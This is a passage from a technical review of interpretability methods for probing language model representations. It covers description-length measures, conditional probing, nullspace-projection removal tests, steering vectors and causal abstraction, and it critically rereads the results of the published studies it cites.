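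Large probe families are harder to measure. Xu and colleagues bound the estimation error by a sum of two terms, one proportional to the family's Rademacher complexity and the other inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples. The families that fit random labels best have the highest Rademacher complexity, so their guarantee is weakest. That weakness counts against the advice to use the largest probe on a treebank the size of the Marathi one.

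#### Rereading the Basque result

BERT may have less usable information than fastText for a given family of probes, so a gain of −0.06 is now possible. But usable information assumes that the researcher can find the best probe in the family, which in practice takes plenty of data, so it does not describe what a probe can learn from 73,000 words.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) call it "rather unintuitive" that vectors should hold the same information as the sentences they encode, and trace this result to the assumption that the true probabilities are known. Their Bayesian mutual information instead measures what an agent with limited data can gain from an input. By this measure, processing the input can help the agent, and additional information can hurt it. The Basque gain could therefore be negative because BERT's additional information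 misleads a probe that has seen too few examples. The published figures do not show whether a larger treebank would make the gain positive. Training the same probes on increasing portions of the Czech treebank, which has over a million words, would show how quickly such errors shrink.

#### Choosing the family

With usable information, the difficulty lies in choosing the probe family $\mathcal{V}$. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, which researchers must justify on grounds outside the theory. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the probe should have exactly the same form as the component of the network that reads the vectors. Using a probe identical in form to a transformer's attention head, the paper found that most of a sentence's syntax tree could be extracted from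 BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. This approach bases the probe's capacity on the network's design, but the result holds only for that component. A frontier avoids committing to one family but leaves open which point on the curve matters.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score, as the gain does, causes a further problem when probes are limited. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that encodes part of speech only where the word alone does not determine it. Few words are ambiguous, so a probe on this representation would do worse than one on word identity, and the gain would be negative even though the representation contains exactly the information that a researcher interested in context is looking for.

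They propose conditional probing, which gives the baseline vector $B$ to both probes. One probe receives $B$ joined to the representation $\phi(X)$, and the other receives $B$ joined to a vector of zeros. The difference between their scores estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi(X) \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \phi(X))$$

A perfect probe would not need the baseline as an input. Pimentel and colleagues prove that their gain already equals the conditional mutual information, because word identity can be computed from the contextual vector. A linear probe may be unable to do that computation, so it needs to be given the baseline.

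Hewitt and colleagues tested the method with linear probes on ELMo, using its non-contextual input layer as the baseline. The table gives the information in bits.

| Property | Simple difference: layer 1 | Simple difference: layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Conditional: layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
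| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, conditioning halves the first layer's lead, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. This partly supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that the first layer looks better because word identity is easier to read there, but word identity does not explain the remaining lead. In RoBERTa, the simple difference for part of speech falls in the later layers, while the conditional measure stays high much deeper into the network, so the information lost is mostly information that was already in the input layer.

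The conditional figure should never be lower than the simple difference, because a probe that also receives the baseline can always ignore it. The first layer's sentiment figures break this rule by about 0.01 bits. The error is small, but it is half the remaining difference between ELMo's layers on part of speech, and the paper gives no error bars.

The method also works with a frontier. A researcher could append a word's fastText vector to every representation of it before training the probes, so that no representation gains or loses from how easily a probe can identify the word. The vector adds weights to the probe, so the baseline curve should come from probes of the same size, with zeros in place of the representation.

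### Presence, linear decodability and complexity

Hewitt and colleagues conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. In their 2026 survey of the linear representation hypothesis, Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a representation contains information, whether a linear probe can decode it, and how complex a decoder must be to extract it. The most accurate probe gives the best evidence of whether the information is present. Usable information, computed for a linear family of probes, measures how well linear probes can decode it, and a frontier of accuracy against complexity shows how complex the decoder must be.

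If vectors preserve the whole sentence, we know before the experiment that the information is present, so only the other two questions remain for anyone studying what a model has learned. Presence needs testing when someone has deliberately discarded information, for example by rounding the vectors heavily or editing them to remove a property such as the writer's gender. To check that the property is gone, a researcher should follow Pimentel and colleagues and use the strongest probe available, since a linear probe can fail to detect a property that remains.

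## Description length and sample size as other measures of effort

Tracing a frontier takes dozens of probes per representation, and the area under it depends on the range of complexity the researcher chooses. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a single measure of both a probe's errors and the effort of learning the task. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors.

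Suppose Alice has the vectors and labels of a treebank, while Bob has only the vectors. If both had the same trained probe, Alice could send label $y$ for vector $x$ in $-\log_2 p(y \mid x)$ bits. A label takes 1 bit if the probe gives it a probability of one half, and 4 bits if the probability is one sixteenth. The total over the treebank is the probe's cross-entropy. But Bob doesn't have Alice's probe, so her message has to convey the probe as well.

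### The online code

The online code, also known as the prequential code, conveys the probe indirectly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the architecture, the training procedure, the random seed and a division of the data into blocks. They then proceed as follows:

1. Alice sends the labels of the first block with a uniform code, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on all the labels sent so far. Their probes are identical because the procedure and the seed are the same.
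3. Alice uses this probe to encode the labels of the next block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

The table shows the cost for 1,000 labels in 16 classes.

| Labels | Training data for the probe | Bits per label | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | none (uniform code) | 4 | 400 |
| 101 to 500 | first 100 labels | 0.8 | 320 |
| 501 to 1,000 | first 500 labels | 0.4 | 200 |

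The total is 920 bits, compared with 4,000 if a uniform code were used for every label. Each probe encodes labels it was not trained on, so memorisation shortens the code only if it helps with new examples. The code is shortest when a probe can learn the task quickly from the vectors.

The first block takes 400 of the 920 bits whatever the vectors contain, so its size matters. Voita and Titov began with 0.1% of their data and roughly doubled the amount at each step. With 950,028 labels and 45 tags, their first block takes about 5 kilobits (thousands of bits) of the 96-kilobit total for ELMo's first layer. If they had begun with 10%, as in the example, the first block alone would have taken about 520 kilobits.

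Voita and Titov estimate how much of the online codelength describes the model by subtracting the final probe's total loss on the whole data set. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls a difference of this kind the regret and treats it as a penalty for model complexity. If the final probe in the example has a loss of 0.1 bits per label on its training data, the data part of the 920 bits is 100 bits and the model part is 820. If the probe had memorised all 1,000 labels, its total loss would be near zero, and almost all of the 920 bits would count towards the model.

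### The variational code

In the variational code, Alice sends the probe explicitly. Sending every weight at full precision would be wasteful, so she and Bob agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights, and training produces a second distribution $\beta$ that describes how precisely the data determine each weight. The codelength is

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha)}_{\text{model cost}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\left[-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\right]}_{\text{data cost}}$$

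A weight that hardly affects the predictions can stay close to its prior and add almost no bits to the model's description. Training minimises the total bits for the model and the labels, so the probe becomes more complex only where this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the model. Voita and Titov chose a prior that also removes whole units from the network.

Suppose we plot the number of bits needed to encode the data against the number needed to encode the model for many probes. The probe with the shortest total code lies at the point on the resulting frontier where adding another bit to the model would no longer save a whole bit of data. The location of this point depends on the size of the treebank. Pimentel and colleagues estimated mutual information on an English treebank of about 204,000 words and a Marathi treebank of about 3,000. If one probe takes 10,000 more bits to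 encode than another, it must save 0.05 bits per label on the English treebank to make up the difference. On the Marathi treebank, it must save 3.3 bits per label, which is more than the entire entropy of the tags.

Pimentel and colleagues object in *Pareto Probing* that the result depends on the prior, which a researcher can always "hack" to favour certain probes. This is one of their reasons for measuring memorisation with shuffled labels instead.

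### Codelengths for real and random tags

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task. Their probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell gives the result for the real task first and the control task second. Codelengths are in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (non-contextual) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
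| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control task, but the control labels take many more bits to encode. Voita and Titov conclude that accuracy is wrong here and codelength is right. But we should expect these accuracies, because layer 0 identifies only the word, and each word in the control task always has the same label.

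The control codes are also long partly because of how the task is designed. Each word type's tag is drawn independently at random, so sending the labels takes, on average, at least as many bits as the number of word types times the entropy of a tag. With 40,000 types and 4 bits per tag, the minimum would be 160 kilobits, even for ideal vectors. Real tags follow patterns that a probe can apply to new words, so they have no such minimum. A longer code for the control task therefore confirms that its labels are arbitrary, but is weak evidence about what ELMo has learned.

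The variational code also shows how large a probe each task requires. On layer 1, training reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real task, but only to 272 and 260 for the control task. Hewitt and Liang had to look for small probes by hand, whereas here training determines the size.

#### Stability

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. The table gives the range of online codelengths in kilobits.

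| ELMo layer | Real task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 163–173 | 275–438 |
| 1 | 87–96 | 477–790 |
| 2 | 107–116 | 696–1,016 |

The paper describes the codelengths as stable across settings. The real task's codelengths are stable, and all ten probes gave the real task a shorter code than the control task and ranked the layers in the same order. But the control task's codelengths vary widely, with the narrowest probes needing the most bits.

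Accuracy follows the same pattern as codelength. On layer 1, it stayed between 97.5% and 97.8% on the real task but ranged from 82.0% to 92.7% on the control task. So the codelengths are stable partly because the real task is easy enough for probes of all these sizes to do about equally well. The ten settings include no linear probe and no hidden layer narrower than 50 units, so they leave out the low-complexity end of the frontier.

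Codelength has a clearer advantage when comparing layers 1 and 2. Layer 1 had the higher accuracy with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%), but layer 2 did with another (97.48% against 97.38%). Layer 1 had a much shorter codelength with all five seeds. Some of codelength's greater sensitivity probably comes from using cross-entropy instead of accuracy, and would remain if we ignored effort.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above layer 0. For dependency labels on layer 1, accuracy was 94.0% with the trained weights and 90.3% with the random ones, while the online codelengths were 74 and 106 kilobits. They report that the variational and online codes agree, but this holds only for large differences. On coreference, where the probe decides whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the variational code for layer 2 is longer with trained weights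 than with random ones (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), but the online code is shorter (55 against 65). Voita and Titov also state that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all seven tasks they tried, yet the online code is slightly shorter for layer 2 on named entities and on relations between nouns.

### Why the ranking can depend on the amount of data

Current studies mostly use the online code, which needs only an ordinary probe. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopts it because accuracy depends heavily on probe settings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends considering description length when weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) probes for features of speech sounds in several languages. Its data sets differ in size, so it compares compression scores, which are the uniform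 codelength divided by the online codelength.

Even after this division, the score depends on the size of the data set. In the example above, the compression score is $2{,}000/720 = 2.8$ after 500 labels and $4{,}000/920 = 4.3$ after 1,000, with the same vectors and task. The early labels take more bits each to encode, and they make up a smaller share of a larger data set, so a language with more data can get a higher score even if its vectors are no better.

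Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show that the amount of training data can also change which representation scores best. Their loss-data curve plots a probe's expected loss on new data, $L(n)$, against the number of training examples, $n$. A conventional probing experiment measures this curve at a single $n$, and the online codelength approximates the area under it up to $n$. If the curves for two representations cross, both measures can rank the representations differently depending on $n$.

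In their theoretical example, the input is a string of random bits, and the label records whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the string itself. Suppose the string has 100 bits and the copy is wrong 10% of the time. A probe on the noisy copy reaches a loss of 0.47 bits almost immediately and never improves. The raw string is nearly useless until the learner has about 100 examples, when it can find the subset by solving a system of equations and predict every label.

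| Examples | Loss: noisy copy | Loss: raw string | Codelength: noisy copy | Codelength: raw string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 | 1 | 23 | 50 |
| 150 | 0.47 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| 300 | 0.47 | 0 | 141 | 100 |

The raw string has the lower loss from about 100 examples, but its codelength stays longer until about 213 because it includes the higher losses on the earlier examples.

#### Fixing the loss instead of the data

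Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss $\varepsilon$ and measuring what it takes to reach it. Surplus description length is the area between the curve and the target:

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(n) - \varepsilon\big)$$

The $\varepsilon$ sample complexity is the smallest number of examples $n$ for which $L(n) \le \varepsilon$.

With a target of 0.5 bits, the surplus in the 1,000-label example is $100 \times 3.5 + 400 \times 0.3 = 470$ bits. The last 500 labels add nothing because their loss is already below the target. The probe missed the target with 100 labels and met it with 500, so the sample complexity is between those two numbers. If the loss keeps falling, collecting more data will not change the surplus. With a target of 0.3 bits, none of the measured losses meets the target, so the researcher can report only that the surplus is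 at least 620 bits.

Whitney and colleagues tried these measures on Voita and Titov's part-of-speech task with ELMo, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1.

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with 461 labels | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Description length with 461 labels | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Loss with 474,838 labels | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Description length with 474,838 labels | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
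| Surplus description length | over 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| Examples needed | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

Layer 0 has the shortest description with 461 labels and by far the longest with 474,838. The paper reports that the best representation depends on the data size, whether measured by loss or by description length. In this experiment, that is true only for description length, since layer 1 has the lowest loss at both sizes. In a second experiment, on images of handwritten digits, the best representation changed under both measures.

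The last row of the table is approximate, because Whitney and colleagues tested a limited number of data sizes and reported the first at which the probe met the target. The layer 2 probe met it only at the largest size in the table, so layer 2 may not need exactly twice as many labels as layer 1.

Changing the target loss can reverse a ranking, as can changing the data size. In the example with random bits, a target of 0.1 bits favours the raw string, which reaches it after about 100 examples, while the noisy copy never does. The noisy copy ranks higher if the target is 0.5 bits, which it reaches almost at once. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting the target to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw input, or to the loss an application requires. They acknowledge that the results also depend on the probe and its training procedure.

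Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, remove the target by using the final model's loss on test data instead:

$$\text{excess description length} = \text{online codelength} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$$

If the final probe in the 1,000-label example has a test loss of 0.35 bits per label, the excess is $920 - 350 = 570$ bits. A researcher can compute this without knowing the lowest achievable loss, but the result again depends on $n$. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure for fine-tuning, where training changes the language model itself, but the formula also applies to probes.

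They argue that the expected excess is zero when the labels are random. This holds for a model whose predictions stay close to uniform, but memorising the labels usually raises $L_{\text{test}}$ and makes the excess negative. They acknowledge that the excess can be negative when training overfits. Their result also does not cover Hewitt and Liang's control task, where memorisation does help on the test text.

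### A probe that switches off weights

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, reduce effort by looking for a part of BERT that already does the task, instead of training a perceptron on BERT's output. Their method learns a mask that sets some of BERT's weights to zero and leaves the others at their original values. It also trains a classification head, which for part-of-speech tagging is a linear layer.

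A mask of zeros and ones has no gradient, so Cao and colleagues give each weight $\phi_i$ a random multiplier $Z_i$ between 0 and 1, with an adjustable parameter $\theta_i$ that makes values near 0 or 1 more likely. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\text{loss}(f(x;\, \phi * Z),\, y)\big] + \lambda R(\theta)$$

Here $f$ is the model with its head, $\phi * Z$ is the set of masked weights, and $R$ is the average probability that a multiplier is not zero. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same method and rounds each multiplier to 0 or 1 after training.

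The table compares the mask with a perceptron with one hidden layer. The scores are accuracy for part-of-speech tagging, labelled attachment score for parsing and F1 for named entity recognition.

| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Random weights above the word vectors | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| | Perceptron | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing | Mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
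| | Perceptron | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | Mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| | Perceptron | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the mask is better than the perceptron at finding properties in a trained model and worse at learning them on its own. The scores on trained models support the first claim. On random models, however, the mask scored lower in only three of the six comparisons, and it scored higher in both comparisons on part of speech. Still, the mask separates trained from random weights more clearly. For parsing, randomizing the weights above the word vectors lowers the score by 32.6 points with the mask and 22.6 with the perceptron.

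Some of the mask's advantage may come from access to the whole network. The perceptron reads only BERT's final output, while the mask can alter the computation in every layer. A perceptron that could read any layer would be a stronger baseline.

They also plotted accuracy against complexity, measured as the number of bits needed to transmit the probe. A mask takes one bit per switch. BERT has 72 weight matrices of the relevant size, so a mask that keeps or removes whole matrices takes 72 bits. For part of speech and parsing, the mask was still accurate at 72 bits, while the perceptron's accuracy dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits. The mask was more accurate at every level of complexity, even when they counted only one bit for each of the perceptron's weights.

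The count leaves out the classification head, which has 13,056 weights for 17 tags. At one bit per weight, including it brings the totals to about 13,100 bits for the mask and 33,100 for the perceptron. This adds the same amount to both, so it does not change which is better, but it reduces the ratio between them from nearly 300 to 2.5. Training both probes on shuffled labels would measure how much each can memorise with its head included.

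### What the experimenter still has to choose

| Measure | Main choices | When to prefer it to a frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Online code | Order of the data, block sizes, probe and training procedure | Comparing many layers on the same labelled data |
| Variational code | Prior over the weights, form of the trained distribution | Finding out how large a probe one task needs |
| Surplus description length, sample complexity | Target loss, probe and training procedure | Labels are expensive and the required quality is known |
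| Mask | Which weights share a switch, how to count bits, classification head | Locating a task within the whole network |
| Area under a frontier | Range of complexity, complexity measure, sample of probes | |

The training procedure used with the online code can change the codelength. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) trains a new model from random weights at each block boundary. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a model of time series, keeps updating one probe and mixes in older examples. A model can learn at different speeds under these two procedures, so they can give different codelengths for the same vectors. The order of the examples also affects the codelength, especially in small data sets, and Donoway and colleagues advise using the same order throughout or averaging over several orders.

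According to the Chronos study, a selective probe should need at least about as many bits for a control task as a uniform code. This is a reasonable test if every example gets its own random label. Voita and Titov's probes would fail it, because they compressed Hewitt and Liang's control labels by a factor of 7 to 17 with the online code. A researcher therefore has to choose a control task that suits the baseline.

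A frontier is more useful when the ranking of two representations may depend on the probe's capacity, because it shows the capacity at which the ranking changes. The loss-data curve shows where the ranking changes with the amount of data. An online code already requires training a probe at each of several data sizes, so researchers can publish the whole curve without extra training, and readers can then apply their own target loss. Researchers could also draw the curve for a small probe and a large one to check whether a representation that needs little data also needs little capacity. Voita and Titov treat both properties as signs of the same regularity in the data. In Whitney and colleagues' example, however, the raw string needs only about 100 examples but requires a learner that can solve equations, which a linear probe cannot do.

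## Why a good frontier does not show that the model uses the information

A probe takes as input only the vectors at the layer being probed, so its accuracy does not depend on what the rest of the network does with them. Deleting every layer of BERT above that one would leave the frontier unchanged. Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of probing.

A statement that a layer "encodes" part of speech can therefore mean three different things:

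| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The property is decodable | Some probe predicts it on held-out text better than the baselines do |
| The property is easy to decode | The frontier levels off at a low complexity |
| The model uses the property | Changing the property inside the model changes the model's output |

A frontier gives evidence for the first two claims. The studies in Belinkov's review disagree on whether ease of decoding is a sign of use. A link is plausible because later layers presumably rely on information that is easy to extract. Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that the more extractable a property was, measured by description length, the more a model's predictions tended to agree with it. Tamkin and colleagues (2020) randomised the weights of selected layers before fine-tuning, and found that the layers with high probing accuracy were not always the ones that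 mattered for learning the same task.

### Early tests of use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) built training sets in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property. If every sentence were in the present tense, for instance, representing tense would not help a model with its task. Belinkov reports that probes could still learn to predict such properties from the trained models' vectors. Since contextual vectors probably preserve nearly the whole sentence, a probe can decode a property simply because the model never discarded it.

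Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests use by removing the property and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. It relies on iterative nullspace projection, a method that Ravfogel and colleagues had published a year earlier:

1. Train a linear probe for the property and take the direction $w$ that it reads, scaled to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every vector: $h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$.
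3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear probe does better than chance.
4. Run the rest of the model on the altered vectors and compare its output with the original output.

If the model gets much worse, it probably relied on something in the directions that the researcher removed.

### Why removing one direction is not enough

Many studies stop after step 2. They remove the one direction that the probe found, then treat a large drop in the model's accuracy as evidence that the model uses the property and a small drop as evidence that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because information about the property usually remains in the model's representations after that direction is removed.

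Suppose a vector contains a yes-or-no property $y$ twice, $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first entry. Setting that entry to zero gives $(0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can still read $y$ perfectly from the second entry. If the model's later layers read the first entry, the model's accuracy falls sharply even though $y$ is still available. If they read the second, the model's accuracy stays the same even though the model may depend on $y$ completely.

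Jiang tested this on small four-layer networks of five types, including transformers, LSTMs and Mamba, a recent recurrent design. The networks learned three tasks: whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones so far (parity), how a series of swaps has reordered three objects, and how deeply nested a sequence of brackets is. Jiang trained each type of network on each task four times, giving 60 cases. In 58 of them, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy after Jiang removed one direction. On the bracket task, a transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy after the removal, while the new probe still scored 100%.

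Jiang then removed up to 100 of the 128 dimensions, one at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random subspaces of the same size. The table shows five of the fifteen combinations. The last two columns give the percentage of its above-chance accuracy that the model lost.

| Task and network | Dimensions removed | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss: probe directions | Loss: random directions |
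|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7 (50) | 97.2 | 0.0 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51.2 (50) | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 85.9 (50) | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| Reordering, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4 (17) | 98.1 | 2.1 |
| Reordering, LSTM | 100 | 56.1 (17) | 92.5 | 0.0 |

Jiang concludes that the networks depend heavily on the property. Removing a single direction had reduced their performance on these two tasks by at most 4.9%, which would have suggested that they hardly used the property.

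The evidence is strong for Mamba-2, where a new probe performed close to chance, but weaker for the LSTMs. Even after Jiang removed 100 dimensions, a new probe still identified parity 85.9% of the time, so by the paper's argument the network's collapse does not show that it depended on parity. It may have depended only on the particular form of parity that the removal disturbed. In twelve of the fifteen combinations, some or all of the runs reached the limit of 100 dimensions before the probe fell to chance, so Jiang's closing statement that the method removes the property from every linear probe holds for only part of the experiment.

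The bracket task also shows why the random comparison matters. Removing 100 random dimensions from the transformer eliminated 58.6% of its above-chance accuracy, so the 93.2% loss from removing the probe's directions is hard to interpret. The difference was much clearer with 32 dimensions, where the loss was 3.8% for random dimensions and 82.9% for the probe's directions.

Jiang also removed one direction at each layer of language models fine-tuned on the bracket task. In Pythia-160M, probe accuracy peaked at layer 11, but removal did the most damage at layer 7, where the model lost 30 percentage points. A researcher who picked the layer with the best frontier would therefore have missed the largest effect. However, this damage measures how fragile a layer is to a small change, which is not the same as how much the model uses the information there.

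### Bracket depth: decodable, but is it used?

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied a task whose correct computation is known. Their transformers, which have two layers with one attention head each, learned to continue sequences with 20 types of bracket. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open and match its type.

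Linear probes could also partly recover the current depth of nesting (correlation 0.67 with the true depth) and the distance between brackets in the tree that the nesting forms (0.35). Removing the depth probe's direction had almost no effect on the model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on brackets at least ten positions apart when Sharma and colleagues removed the distance probe's directions.

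| Dimensions removed (of 64) | Distance probe's directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

The model depended less on the directions the probe found than on random directions. By contrast, blocking the second layer's attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered performance on harder versions of the task by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random attention link.

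Sharma and colleagues varied the capacity of the depth probe to check whether overfitting explained its poor results on longer and more deeply nested sequences. They tried four penalty strengths and also restricted the probe to a few principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. Every version did worse on those sequences than guessing the average depth. A frontier requires this kind of sweep, although theirs included only linear probes. Even a complete sweep would not have shown whether the model uses the depth information, because changing the probe does not change the model's computation.

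Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model does not need depth and distance, but their experiment tests this only at the end of the computation. The probes read the output of the second layer, which is the last, and the removal appears to have taken place there too. By then the model has already found the matching bracket, so removing depth from the final vectors cannot affect the search. In a separate experiment, they copied vectors from a correct run into a run with a corrupted bracket. Copying them just before the second layer's attention step repaired none of the errors, and copying them just after it repaired all of them.

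Their appendix supports this reading. When they removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes, the share of attention on the correct bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. They accept that the directions take part in the search, though they report no random comparison for this test. They also do not report training a new probe after each removal, so it is unclear whether the removals erased depth and distance. The study is good evidence that the model depends on one attention link, but weaker evidence that it ignores depth and distance.

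### Steering where probes fail

Conversely, a researcher can sometimes control a model's behaviour at a layer where no probe can read the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* examined this with function vectors. To make one for the task of naming a country's capital, the study took the average of the model's internal vectors over prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over prompts without them. Adding this difference to the vectors for a new prompt can make the model carry out the task without any examples.

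The study tested six models on 12 tasks, for a total of 72 pairs of model and task. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral families. The study used three decoders of increasing capacity on prompts without examples. The first, the logit lens, applies the model's own output layer directly to an intermediate vector and needs no training. The second, a restricted version of the tuned lens, rescales and shifts each entry of the vector before applying the output layer. The third is a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units.

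| Simplest decoder that could read the answer | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 5 |
| None of them | 5 |

The standard for counting an answer as readable was low. At the best layer, the correct token had to be among the decoder's ten highest-scoring tokens at least 10% of the time. The probe also had to beat a control trained on shuffled answers by 5 percentage points. In the five pairs where every decoder failed, steering still produced the right answer 44 to 90% of the time at the best settings.

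The study describes these five pairs as invisible to every decoder it tried, but its test was too weak to show this for three of them. For those three, the task was to name an object's colour, and the data contain only about eight colours, so a probe that ignores the object and lists the common colours will nearly always have the right one in its top ten. The real probes scored 82 to 88% and the control probes 88 to 99%, so these scores don't show whether the vectors contain the colour. Counting only the probe's first choice would have been more informative.

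The trained probes also missed answers that were clearly present in the vectors. For past tenses in the base version of Mistral, the logit lens had the correct token in its top ten 100% of the time, while the probe scored zero. The study tested each probe on words missing from its training set, and most verbs have a past tense that no other verb shares. The probe therefore had to produce tokens that had never been correct answers in training, which it had no way to learn. This probably accounts for much of the collapse across the study, where 426 of the 591 probes that reached at least 95% on their training words scored below 10% on the test words. The study attributes the collapse to memorisation, which correctly describes the probes but is little evidence about what the vectors contain.

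Successful steering does not prove that the answer was present either. The decoders read vectors from runs without steering, and the model may compute the answer only after a function vector specifies the task. This happens with object colours in the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, where the logit lens found the colour in about 1% of cases before steering and 92% afterwards. In the base version of Llama, the logit lens almost never found the first letter of a word, even after steering. Steering shows that a change at one layer can control the output, but not that the model normally stores the answer at that layer or would use it.

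### Flexible mappings make causal tests too easy to pass

Probing cannot establish use, but researchers cannot solve this just by replacing frontiers with interventions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions have the same problem with capacity that probes do.

They studied causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A simple algorithm for this first works out whether the second clause begins with the first name or the second, and then gives the other name. To test whether a network computes this intermediate step, a researcher proceeds as follows:

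1. Learn a reversible mapping $\phi$ that turns a layer's vector into new coordinates, with a few of them reserved for the intermediate step.
2. Run the network on two sentences, and replace the reserved coordinates of the first sentence with those of the second.
3. Convert the result back into an ordinary vector with $\phi^{-1}$ and let the network finish.
4. Check whether the network's answer is what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

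Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of correct answers. Researchers usually require $\phi$ to be linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, under a few assumptions. The two main ones are that each input has its own vector at every layer and that, for each possible output, some vector produces it. A mapping with unlimited flexibility can then identify both sentences from their vectors, compute the algorithm's answer, and give the network a vector that produces that answer. The mapping does the computation itself, just as an expressive probe can learn part of speech by itself.

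The experiments also cover networks that fail the task, which the theorem does not. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and varied the depth of a non-linear mapping. The match was perfect for untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. It was also high for the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task, though lower than before training. In the largest model, which began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, an eight-layer mapping gave an almost perfect match at every stage of training. We therefore cannot infer anything about what the model has learned from a high score with this mapping.

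The simpler mappings were more informative. Mappings with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only as the largest model's training advanced, and the accuracy of linear mappings roughly followed the model's own. Sutter and colleagues say this makes the linear results look more trustworthy, but that they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn part of the task. Their dilemma is that a linear mapping may miss what the network encodes non-linearly, while a flexible one can find an algorithm that the network does not have, and there is no principled way to choose how flexible the mapping should be.

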